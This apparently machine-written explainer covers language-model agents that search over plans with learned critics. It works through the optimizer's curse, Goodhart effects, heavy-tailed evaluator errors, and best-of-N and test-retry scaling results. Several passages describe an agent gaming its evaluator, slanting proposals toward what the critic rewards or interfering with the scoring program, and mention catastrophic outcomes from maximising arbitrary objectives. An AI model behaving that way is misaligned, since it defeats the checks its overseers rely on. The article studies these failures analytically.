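# Do Language-Model Agents That Search Over Plans Exploit Their Evaluators' Errors, and Does That Limit Them?

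## What is an agent that searches over plans with a learned evaluator?

A language-model agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, in repeated steps, towards a goal. It might run code, fill in web forms, send email or book a hall. The simplest kind, a reactive agent, reads the current state of the task at each step and produces one next action. A planning agent first generates several candidate plans, estimates how each would turn out, and carries out the one with the best estimate. A plan here is any sequence of actions that the agent can score before carrying it out, from a single click to a two-month campaign.

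Such an agent needs a source of proposals, which are the candidate plans before any selection, and an evaluator that scores or accepts plans. A language model usually writes the proposals. Many agents also have a simulated world model, a learned model that predicts the results of an action, so that the evaluator can judge a predicted outcome and not just the text of the plan. A search procedure determines how many candidates to consider, how far ahead to look and which candidates to keep. One model can fill several of these roles. Wang, Wu and Xu (2025), in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, trained a game-playing agent in which a single small language model predicts the result of each available move, judges how promising a position is, and chooses a move.

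An exact checker, such as a proof checker, is an evaluator that never accepts a wrong answer to the formal question it receives. A learned critic is an evaluator trained on data or made by prompting a language model. Examples include reward models, which predict human ratings; value functions, which estimate how well things will go from a given state; and language models that act as judges. A learned critic can accept a plan that does not work, which is called a false positive. Its score for a plan may therefore differ from the plan's true value, which is what the plan achieves when the agent carries it out.

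### From proposal to choice

WebDreamer, a web-browsing agent that Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built, goes through the whole cycle in a form simple enough to write on one line:

a* = the action a in A with the highest score(sim(o, a))

Here o is what the agent currently observes (a screenshot of a web page), A is the set of candidate actions, sim predicts what each action would lead to, and score rates the prediction. The language model samples a handful of candidate actions and removes the irrelevant ones. For each remaining action, a model writes a short description of how the page would change. GPT-4o grades each simulated outcome as complete (1.0), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the agent averages several grades. In one example, the agent compares clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into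 the search box. "Electronics" gets the top score, 0.8, so the agent clicks it, observes the real page that loads, and starts again. Language models supply the proposals, the simulation and the score, and none of these is exact.

The same cycle applies to more open-ended tasks. Suppose a small company asks an agent to organise the launch of a new bicycle light. The agent drafts sixteen plans. One spends most of the budget on a trade fair, another sends test units to cycling journalists eight weeks ahead, and a third opens discounted pre-orders through a dozen popular video makers. The simulated world model predicts the outcome of each plan. It predicts that the journalist plan will lead to five reviews and 900 units sold in the first month, and that the pre-order plan will bring in 3,000 orders in a week, with prompt delivery. A learned critic, prompted with a description of a good launch,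 scores the trade fair plan 55 out of 100, the journalist plan 70 and the pre-order plan 88. The other thirteen plans score lower, so the agent opens pre-orders.

The plan's true value becomes known months later. Perhaps the factory slips by five weeks and a third of the buyers want their money back. The simulator may have mispredicted delivery, or the critic may have given too much weight to order counts and too little to refunds. The search procedure receives only the score of 88, and these two errors cannot be distinguished from that score.

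The launch agent used best-of-N, the simplest search procedure, which draws N candidates, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Beam search scores unfinished plans. The agent might keep four partial plans, extend each in five ways, score the twenty results and keep the best four, repeating this until the plans are complete. The evaluator's scores are used at every step, so a plan that scores low early is removed for good. Tree search stores the partial plans as branches and can return to an earlier branch when the current one scores poorly. Monte Carlo tree search, a common variant, chooses which branch to explore next using each branch's average score so far, plus a bonus for branches it has rarely tried.

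An agent can build its search tree in the real environment or in a simulated one. Backtracking is difficult in a real environment, since a web agent that has submitted an order can't undo it by returning to the previous page. Gu and colleagues give this as a main reason for simulating first.

Re-planning at each step, which control engineers call model-predictive control, can be combined with any of these. The agent searches, carries out only the first action of the chosen plan, observes the result and searches again. This is called closed-loop planning, as opposed to open-loop planning, in which the agent carries out the whole plan without revising it. WebDreamer is closed-loop, as is a launch agent that checks the first day's orders before paying for more advertising. Re-planning helps only with problems the agent can observe. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of kitchen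 plans, describes a robot that slices raw chicken and then cuts salad on the same unwashed board. Every action succeeds and no error message appears, so nothing prompts a new plan.

Search pressure is how strongly a procedure favours high scores. It increases with more candidates, a deeper search, or a lower temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice is).

### Planning with a sound checker, and without one

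Much of the interest in attaching simulators and evaluators to language models comes from doubts that the models can plan unaided. The best-known doubter is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta in 2025 to found AMI Labs. He holds that current systems cannot plan ahead because they do not understand cause and effect in the physical world, according to Money.bg's *Един от създателите на технологията зад ChatGPT е убеден*, a Bulgarian retelling of a Quartz article. In Seoul in October 2026, he granted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but argued that most information about the real world is much less predictable, as IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) relays from the Korea Herald. He proposes a system that learns to predict the results of its actions.

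WebDreamer is some evidence against the strong form of this view, at least for websites. It relies on a language model's existing knowledge of web pages to simulate them. With GPT-4o as the simulator, the agent completed 37 of 100 tasks on live sites, compared with 26 for a reactive agent. The gain depended on which model was the simulator, though. On another set of 104 live tasks, success rose from 20.2% to 25.0% with GPT-4o but fell to 18.3% with an off-the-shelf 72-billion-parameter model. That drop is only two tasks, so it is safer to read it as no gain than as harm.

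Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University shares this doubt but draws a different conclusion. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models are good at guessing plans but bad at judging them, so the judging should happen outside the model. In the LLM-Modulo design, the model writes a candidate plan and a set of critics checks it. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether each action is possible at that point in the plan, whether the timings fit, and whether the plan stays within budget. Soft critics assess matters such as style and preference, and may themselves be language models. A controller combines the critics' feedback into a new prompt, and the model tries again. The system returns a plan only after every hard critic has accepted it.

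For problems in the formal planning language PDDL, the hard critic can be VAL, a program that checks a plan against a written model of the domain. GPT-4 alone solved about a third of the problems in Blocks World, a toy domain of stacking blocks. With up to fifteen rounds of feedback from VAL, success rose to 82%. When the experimenters disguised the names of the actions and objects, success reached only about 10%, even with this feedback, because the language model could no longer produce plausible candidates for VAL to check. The few plans that passed VAL's check were still correct.

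VAL also guarantees only that a plan works in the written model of the domain, which a person has to get right, perhaps with a language model's help. If the written model omits the fact that blocks can slip, VAL will pass plans that drop them.

The LLM-Modulo paper concluded that language models cannot improve their plans by self-critique, a claim that is now too strong for the better models. It reported that GPT-4 did worse at graph colouring when it criticised its own answers, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and abandoned them. Lu and colleagues tested newer models on 100 cooking tasks. The best model on first drafts, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote only 17 error-free plans. One round of self-criticism then cut the number of faulty plans from 89 to 56 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 87 to 65 for GPT-5.4, but only from 100 to 99 for Llama 3.3 70B. More than half of the plans still contained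 an error afterwards, and part of the judgement came from people, since the researchers had given the models a checklist of typical mistakes.

LeCun's own design gives up the sound checker altogether. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent with six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module turns each predicted state into a number that stands for discomfort. A short-term memory stores states and costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task. In the planning mode, the agent adds up the cost over the predicted states:

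F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]), where C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

The actor then revises its actions to make the cost F as low as it can, takes the first action, and repeats the process from what it observes next. A low cost here is equivalent to a high score. The intrinsic cost, IC, is hard-wired, and LeCun insists that learning must not change it, so that the agent's basic drives do not drift. TC is a trained critic that predicts future intrinsic cost. LeCun notes that the procedure is ordinary model-predictive control, except that the world model and the cost function are learned.

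The hard-wired intrinsic cost looks like the counterpart of VAL, but during planning it is applied to states that the world model has predicted. If the world model wrongly predicts that a robot will stop short of the stairs, the intrinsic cost will register no harm. The trained critic adds its own errors, and Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists how to train it among the details still to be settled. However, the design can in principle plan for situations that nobody has described in a formal language.

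### Why open-ended goals fall to learned critics

Whether an exact checker can exist depends on the task. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey preprint, sorts environments by the laws that govern them. Software is easy to check because one can run the program and compare the result with the prediction. Predictions about physical motion can often be checked against known equations. In science, the mechanisms are only partly known, so checking a prediction requires an experiment. Social outcomes are hard to check because people's beliefs about a situation change it, and what counts as a good outcome depends partly on norms.

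The success of a product launch depends mostly on social behavior. The bicycle light may sell because cyclists think other cyclists are buying it, and no program can verify that in advance. There is also no agreed formal definition of "a successful launch" for a checker to test. The sixteen plans would rank differently depending on whether success meant sales in the first month, the firm's reputation after a year or how well the founder sleeps. Kambhampati and colleagues say much the same about essay writing, which they count among the tasks with little possibility of a verifier.

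Some parts of the launch plan can be checked exactly. A few lines of code can confirm that the costs stay within budget, that no two events need the same hall on the same evening, and that the advertising starts after the legal review. LLM-Modulo would rightly make these checks hard critics. They will rule out some bad plans, but many will remain, and the agent still has to choose among them by expected success. Formalising more of the world helps, but it takes work. To check cooking plans, Lu and colleagues had to define 77 actions and 262 objects and correct the definitions by hand, and those definitions cover only one room of a house. A learned critic or a human reviewer has to judge whatever nobody has formalised, and a human reviewer cannot read thousands of candidate plans.

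### Error, selection and aim

Discussions of this subject often conflate three things that can occur separately. The first, an evaluator error, is a wrong score. If the critic gives the pre-order plan 88 and its true value is 50, the score is 38 points too high, and it would be just as wrong if the agent had drafted only that plan.

Selection can favour the critic's errors only when there are several candidates. Suppose all sixteen plans are equally good and the critic's scores are right on average, but some are too high and some too low. The agent takes the plan with the top score, which is one the critic overrates. Evaluator exploitation is the selection of plans whose score is high because the evaluator errs. It needs no intent to deceive, just as the highest bidder in an auction can overpay without anyone deceiving them.

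An agent that aims at the score itself, by contrast, would write its launch plan to score well or would interfere with the scoring program. It might add confident sales figures, for instance, because it has learned that the critic rewards them. Its proposals are slanted before any selection takes place. Selection alone can also produce a high score and a disappointing launch, but the remedies differ. A less biased critic or a smaller N may fix the selection effect without changing what the agent aims at.

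People who accept that agents exploit their evaluators' errors still disagree about what this means for safety. Some think it makes agents safer, because an agent that searches hard over long, ambitious plans, including dangerous ones, will keep choosing plans that look excellent but fail in reality. Others think it makes them more dangerous, because selecting plans this way makes an agent's behaviour hard to predict and pushes it towards plans that game its evaluator.

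## Why does choosing the best-scored plan favour the evaluator's mistakes?

Every score that a planning agent uses has two parts:

score = true value + error

The error includes the simulator's mistakes as well as the critic's. Assume that the evaluator is unbiased, so that for any one plan its errors would average out to zero over many scorings. The winning plan's score is still too high on average, whether or not the plans are equally good, and the proof is short. The winner's score is at least as high as the score of the truly best plan, since otherwise the agent would have chosen that plan. The winner's true value is at most the truly best plan's true value. Therefore:

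winner's score − winner's true value ≥ best plan's score − best plan's true value

The error in the truly best plan's score averages zero, because which plan is truly best doesn't depend on the scores. The error in the chosen plan's score is always at least as large, so it averages at least zero, and more than zero if errors can ever make a different plan score highest.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote for decision analysts, who rank options by estimates such as expected net present value. The proof holds for any shape of error distribution, whether or not the errors of different plans are related.

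Smith and Winkler's simplest case has three options, each with a true value of 0, and scoring errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three scores averages 0.85, all of which is error. With thirty such options, the average would be about 2. The expected disappointment, which is the average gap between the chosen option's score and its true value, shrinks when the options really differ, though more slowly than the original paper reported. When the three true values are 1 apart, it is 0.54 according to Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction, up from 0.22 in the original, and the best option gets the highest score 73% of the time. When the values are 3 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07. An agent that drafts sixteen similar launch plans from one prompt is therefore more exposed to scoring errors than one whose plans differ widely in quality.

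### Normal errors

How much the curse matters depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the true values of an agent's proposals follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0, the value of an average proposal, and variance 1, and that the errors follow the same distribution independently of the true values. The scores then have variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the winner of a best-of-100 search has an expected score of 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Because true value and error have the same distribution, each contributes half of that score on average, and the winner's expected true value is about 1.77.

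With 10,000 candidates, the expected score is about 5.45 and the expected true value about 2.72. The gap between them has grown from 1.77 to 2.72, but so has the true value. An agent that takes scores at face value will greatly overestimate its chosen plan, but it still does better by searching more.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for other variances, again with normal, independent errors:

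expected true value = average true value + (score − average score) × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

If the error's variance is four times that of the true value, a plan's expected true value is only a fifth of its score. The best-scored of 100 plans then scores about 5.61 and has a true value of about 1.12. Because this relationship is linear with a positive slope, a higher score always means a higher expected true value. But Gao and colleagues saw true value rise and then fall as they selected harder against real reward models, and concluded that something other than well-behaved noise must be involved.

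Correlation between error and true value does not by itself produce such a turn. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) keeps both normally distributed but lets them depend on each other. The slope becomes (a + c) / (a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. It is positive whenever a is larger than b, and negative only if c is below −a, meaning that the evaluator overrates bad plans so strongly that higher scores go with lower true values throughout. That evaluator would already do harm with two candidates, so no evaluator in this family helps at N = 10 and hurts at N = 10,000.

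The Gaussian example also makes the optimistic assumption that the ten-thousandth candidate's score is as informative as the first's. That can't hold for a critic trained on limited data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model a language model's possible responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, about which the agent has only M pairwise comparisons. They prove that, however hard the agent searches, its gain over the average response cannot exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of responses that suit a given prompt. This cap rises very slowly with more data. Doubling it would mean raising 2pM from, say, a thousand to a trillion. The cap makes further search useless, but it doesn't make it harmful.

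The standard remedy for the optimizer's curse is to discount high scores, and Smith and Winkler recommend doing so with Bayes' rule. In the example with equal variances, the agent halves every score and expects the best-scored of 100 plans to be worth 1.77, which is correct on average. However, the agent still chooses the same plan, because halving every score doesn't change their order. The discount changes the choice only when some scores are noisier than others. For example, a plan that scores 3 with an error variance of 4 has a discounted score of 0.6, while a plan that scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25 has a discounted score of 1.6, so the agent should choose the second plan.

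Applying the discount requires knowing how widely true values vary and how large the errors are. A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates such quantities from the whole group of options. Smith and Winkler used one, and so did an article on decision trees published a year later, according to a blog post by one of its authors, *The optimizer's curse* (2026). For a learned critic, the size of the errors is harder to estimate than the spread of true values. Grading the same plan several times, as WebDreamer does, reveals only the part of the error that changes from one grading to the next. If the critic overrates pre-order campaigns every time, the grades will agree and the error will look small.

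### Heavy-tailed errors

Choosing the best-scored plan can stop helping if the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are a familiar example of a heavy-tailed distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that under heavy-tailed error, the expected true value of plans scoring above a threshold can fall back to the average of all proposals as the threshold rises without limit. In that case, the agent would have done as well, on average, by carrying out its first draft.

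The theorem requires the error to be independent of the true value, and the average true value to be finite. The error must also be subexponential, a slightly stronger property than heavy-tailed: when two independent errors add up to a huge total, the reason is almost always that one of them is huge. Finally, the true value must have a much thinner tail than the error. In symbols, for some p greater than 1,

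t^p × P(true value > t) / P(error > t) → 0 as t grows

However, Kwa and colleagues prove that harder selection raises true value without limit when true value has no upper limit and the errors are independent, with tails thinner than any exponential.

Whether a high score is evidence of a good plan depends on the tail of the evaluator's error. Suppose a plan scores 10, and true value and error are both standard normal. The most likely combination is a true value of 5 and an error of 5. Standard normal density is proportional to exp(−x²/2), so this combination has a density proportional to exp(−25), compared with exp(−50) for a true value of 0 and an error of 10. A high score is therefore evidence of a good plan. When the error is heavy-tailed, one extreme error is much more likely than two moderately large values together. A score of 10,000 then indicates that the error was about 10,000,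 and the plan's true value is like that of a randomly chosen proposal.

In an invented example, the errors are normally distributed as before, but one plan in 1,000 also triggers a flaw in the evaluator that adds between 100 and 10,000 points to the plan's score. If any candidate triggers the flaw, the agent chooses the plan with the largest bonus, and that plan's expected true value is about 0.

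| Candidates | Expected true value, normal errors only | Chance that no candidate triggers the flaw | Expected true value with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 99% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 90% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 37% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | under 0.01% | 0.00 |

A test with 10 or even 100 candidates would hardly reveal the flaw. The bonuses in this example have an upper limit, so the error is not strictly heavy-tailed, but within the range the search covers, it behaves as if it were.

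An evaluator that never gives more than 100 points avoids this form of the problem, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. But a cap on rewards would leave a share-trading agent with no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses. A cap also makes ties common. If 300 of 10,000 plans score the full 100, the score gives no basis for choosing among them.

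It is not clear whether the learned critics in use have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normal. A direct search for token sequences with extreme scores found nothing above 2.24, against an average of 0.33. The search covered very little of the space, and both models are small by current standards and grade text, not plans. Even so, heavy tails look like a poor explanation for the decline Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in that study depended on the true value, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the two they tested.

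### Errors that depend on the plan

An earlier post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, advised that one can optimise at full speed when the error is light-tailed. That advice assumes the error is independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues give an example of how easily it fails otherwise. True values are again normal with variance 1. The evaluator scores a plan exactly if its true value is above 1 or below −1, and gives the middling plans in between a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. No tail is heavy, and no kind of plan is overrated on average. But a score of 8 almost certainly belongs to a middling plan, because a true value of 8 is far rarer than an error of 7. Kwa and colleagues say the chosen plan's expected true value approaches 0, the average, as the agent selects from more and more candidates. But working it through gives 1, because the best middling plans need the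 smallest errors to reach a high score. Either way, the agent ends up with a middling plan, however many candidates it draws.

Choosing the best-scored plan can also give a worse result than the average plan. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form. True values average 1 and cannot go below 0, the error has a heavy tail, and plans with low true values tend to have larger errors. As the score threshold rises, the expected true value of the plans that pass it falls to 0, the worst possible. A launch plan that promises impossible delivery dates has the same structure, because the promise that brings in orders in the simulation leads to refunds in reality.

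A search that goes beyond a language model's usual proposals could do far worse than that. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare an agent that acts at random with a very capable one that maximises an arbitrary reward function. A humanoid robot with an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random function of its camera images would rearrange the world to produce those images, and nearly all such arrangements are bad for people. The paper proves that objectives based on outcomes lead to results of this kind unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The proof assumes that most possible outcomes are much worse than the status quo, and that the agent can find the policy that is best by its own objective. Choosing the best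 of 16 launch plans is very far from finding that policy. How bad it is to do "no better than average" therefore depends on which average is meant, and the average of a language model's drafts is much safer than the average of everything possible.

When a learned critic's errors depend on the plan, the most likely reason is that some plans are unlike anything in its training data. Gao and colleagues describe a reward model whose training data contain only cases in which longer answers are better. The model learns to score longer answers higher in every case, and selection then favours answers so long that the extra length no longer helps.

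A small calculation shows how this makes the true value of the chosen plan rise and then fall. Let x measure how aggressive a launch plan is, and let the critic's score be x. The true value is x − x²/5. For x between 0 and 0.5, where the critic had its training data, the two never differ by more than 0.05, so the critic would look accurate in any test on similar plans. If x varies across proposals like a standard normal variable, the highest x among 100 proposals is around 2.5, and that plan has a true value of 1.25. The highest among 10,000 is around 3.9, which is a better score, but that plan's true value is only 0.86. The example has no random noise. The critic's error is negligible for typical plans and largest where the score is highest.

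### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure, and those described so far belong to two of them. In the regressional kind, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for noise. The Gaussian example is the standard case. Independent heavy-tailed error is also regressional, but the paper's model uses normal noise and so does not show how severe the effect can be.

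In the extremal kind, selection reaches a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes. The measure may be a simplification that was good enough within the observed range, as with the critic that missed the x² term. Or the world may work differently in the new region, as when a factory that can make 1,000 lights a month receives 3,000 orders. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their experiments to this kind. Kwa and colleagues' suspicion about dependent errors is compatible with that, because a critic that fails on unfamiliar answers makes errors that depend on the answer.

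The causal kind arises when acting on a correlation breaks it. Suppose that past launches with many video reviews did well because good products attract reviewers. A critic trained on those launches will rightly associate reviews with success. If the agent then pays for fifty reviews of a mediocre light, it will get the reviews, but they won't make the launch succeed. More data of the same sort won't fix this, since the correlation in the data is real. This problem can affect any agent that carries out its plans.

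The adversarial kind requires somebody else with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant give the possibly legendary example of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Similarly, an advertising firm that knows what the launch agent's critic rewards could inflate its audience figures. A proposal-writing model that aims at the score itself would also count as an adversary. Gao and colleagues did not think the models in their experiments were capable enough for such strategies, and warned that the trends they measured might break down for models that were.

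Manheim and Garrabrant say that the regressional effect cannot be avoided, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to beat, using Bayes' rule. These claims are compatible because Bayes' rule can correct the agent's expectation from 3.55 to 1.77, but no discount will recover the 2.51 that an exact evaluator would have found among the same 100 plans. *Embedded Agency* points out that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply outside the familiar range. When it does, a discount fitted to ordinary plans is wrong.

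### When the evaluator only accepts or rejects

Many evaluators give no graded score. A test suite passes or fails a program, and a language model acting as a judge may answer only yes or no. Let p be the share of proposals that work, and f the false-positive rate, the share of failing proposals that the evaluator accepts. If the evaluator accepts every working plan, Bayes' rule gives:

share of accepted plans that work = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

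Suppose 1% of 10,000 proposed plans work, and an evaluator accepts every working plan but has a false-positive rate of 5%. It accepts 100 working plans and 495 failing ones, so about 17% of the accepted plans work. If only 0.01% of the proposals work, it accepts one working plan and about 500 failing ones, and the share drops to about 0.2%, even though its error rates are the same. For half of the accepted plans to work, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the share of proposals that work, which in the second case is 1 in 10,000.

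Ambitious plans are usually at the low end of this scale because they have many parts that must all succeed. If each step works with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a plan of 44 steps works about 1% of the time and a plan of 87 steps about 0.01% of the time. Ambitious plans are also often new, so the language model has fewer successful examples to imitate and the evaluator has fewer to learn from, which may raise f as p falls.

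In principle, checking every step can avoid this problem. Suppose the evaluator accepts a bad step 5% of the time and makes these mistakes independently. A plan with nine bad steps would then almost never pass, and about 62% of the accepted 87-step plans would work. If the evaluator instead made one overall judgement with a 5% false-positive rate, only 0.2% of the accepted plans would work. The improvement depends on failures being visible in individual steps, and a launch can fail even when every booking, payment and advertisement was in order.

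In this case, unlike in best-of-N with graded scores, drawing more candidates does not change the chance that an accepted plan works, because the formula does not contain N. If an agent keeps sampling plans for one fixed problem until the evaluator accepts one, a plan accepted on the five-hundredth draw is as likely to work as one accepted on the first. More draws only make it more likely that the agent gets an accepted plan at all.

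In practice nobody knows p, but a long run of rejections is evidence that it is low. Suppose half of an agent's problems are easy, with p = 50%, and half are hard, with p = 0.1%, while f is 5% for both. Of the plans accepted on the first draw, 87% work, because most of them come from easy problems. When the first acceptance comes on the tenth draw, the problem is nearly always hard, and only about 4% of the accepted plans work.

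In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a simple version of this for mathematical reasoning. The false-positive share does not depend explicitly on N, but it rises with N among problems whose observed pass rate is 1/N. Human graders found the same pattern, with false positives making up 28% of accepted answers on problems that needed two attempts and 49% on those that needed five to eight.

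All of this assumes that the agent draws each plan independently. An agent may instead revise a rejected plan using the evaluator's feedback. Some of these revisions fix the plan, but others only remove what triggered the rejection. If the second kind is common, f rises with every round, and the share of accepted plans that work can fall even on a single fixed problem.

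## When does drawing more candidates stop helping?

Best-of-N on single answers is the cleanest test of evaluator exploitation. A language model answers one question N times, an evaluator picks the answer it scores highest, and a more reliable evaluator then measures that answer's quality. The test involves no simulated world or later steps, so any gap between the answer's score and its true quality comes from the first evaluator.

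### Scaling laws for learned critics

Measuring the gap requires true values for thousands of answers, which is expensive if people have to supply them. Gao and colleagues instead used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, as the true values. They had the gold model compare pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those comparisons. They then used a smaller model to pick the best of N answers and scored that answer with the gold model.

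They measured search pressure by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the selected answers differ, as a group, from the language model's usual answers. For best-of-N it has an exact formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula can be derived by ranking every answer the model might give by its score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single random answer is equally likely to have any rank u in that range. The best of N answers has a rank with density N × u^(N−1), since any of the N can be the best and the other N − 1 must rank below it. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over best-of-N answers. The average of log u over those answers is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. It grows slowly, from 1.8 at N = 16 to 3.6 at N = 100 and 8.2 at N = 10,000.

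With d as the square root of the KL divergence, a simple curve fitted the gold scores:

gain in true value = d × (a − b × d)

Here a measures how fast selection increases the gain at first, and b measures how fast the small model's errors reduce it. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it with up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold scores well. Larger reward models had a smaller b.

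Past the peak, the gain shrinks slowly as candidates are added. Suppose a critic's curve peaks at N = 100. By the formula, best-of-10 gets 86% of the peak gain, best-of-10,000 wastes computing but still keeps 74%, and the gain disappears only at about five million candidates. Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself to raise its scores, can move much further from the model's usual answers than best-of-N can, because each training step starts from the result of the previous one.

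Gao and colleagues compared answering models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found no sign that the larger one exploited the same critic more. The larger model gained less from selection because its first answers were better, but the true value of its answers peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between score and true value was almost the same. This is weak evidence, because they compared only two sizes and both models are very small by 2026 standards.

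The gold model is also a learned critic, built like the small ones, so any mistakes it shares with them count as true value in this design. Answers that raters like but that aren't what they want also count as true value. The measured gap is therefore probably smaller than the real one.

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues re-examined these laws with newer models. Gao and colleagues had found that the curve varied regularly with the size of the reward model, but had not found such a pattern for the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained critics of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each critic, they drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and recorded the gain at the best N.

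This peak gain grew with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest critic, that form explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to distinguish the two forms for that critic. When the researchers added noise that flipped about a third of the labels, the fits fell to around 95%.

In practice, the amount of data used to train the critic, M, limits how many candidates are worth drawing. The useful KL divergence grows with log M, and the KL divergence of best-of-N is roughly log N − 1, so the useful N can grow at most in proportion to M. The theory guarantees useful search only up to about √M. A critic trained on a hundred times more data would therefore support between ten and a hundred times more candidates, for a modest extra gain. The theory predicts only a plateau, so the b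 in the older curve still has to be measured.

### Retrying until the tests pass

Programmers rarely use a graded critic. They run tests, and an agent can keep writing programs until one passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines how much this helps a weak model on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The evaluator was each task's original unit tests, which cover only some of the possible inputs. A much larger set of hidden tests determined whether a program was counted as correct, and a program that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones was a false positive. Most models wrote at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task.

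Most of the false positives had ordinary bugs. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Others failed on an empty list or were too slow for large inputs. The false positives also tended to be less readable than correct programs, for example in their variable names.

If a model may retry without limit, it will eventually pass the original tests on almost every task. Its accuracy then equals the share of its passing programs that are correct, averaged over tasks, and more retries cannot raise it further. For several weaker models, this ceiling was below GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy, so they could never match it by retrying. About half of the HumanEval tasks and 40% of the MBPP tasks had tests weak enough to pass many incorrect programs, and these tasks caused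 most of the effect.

Accuracy rises towards the ceiling and never falls, so the ceiling alone is no reason to stop early. Further attempts become harmful when a wrong program is worse than no program. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1, each false positive a penalty of between 0 and 8, and finding no passing program a value of 0. They treated computing as free. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. If the penalty is high enough, the best number of attempts is zero, because even the first passing program is too risky to use.

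Their simple model of the process shows how such numbers arise. For Llama 3.1 8B, they classify 58% of HumanEval tasks as easy, where each attempt has an 87% chance of being correct, and 42% as hard, where the chance is 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures give the following results.

| Attempts allowed | Correct program | False positive | No program | Last attempt pays if a false positive costs less than |
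|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 33% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 18% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 67% | 21% | 12% | 0.7 |
| No limit | 72% | 28% | 0% | 0.6 |

The last column is the ratio of new correct programs to new false positives at that attempt. It drops quickly because the easy tasks are soon finished and the retries go to the hard ones. If a false positive does twice as much harm as a correct program does good, the agent should try once and give up if the program fails the tests. If it does six times as much harm, the agent should not try at all.

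Stroebl and colleagues report that the best number of attempts is often below ten. For the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models, however, false positives became more common only gradually, and the best number was much higher when bugs did little harm. The researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference. The models in the study are also long out of date, and people wrote the tests, whereas a coding agent would often have to write its own. The ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any evaluator with false positives, but the figure of ten is specific to these models and tasks.

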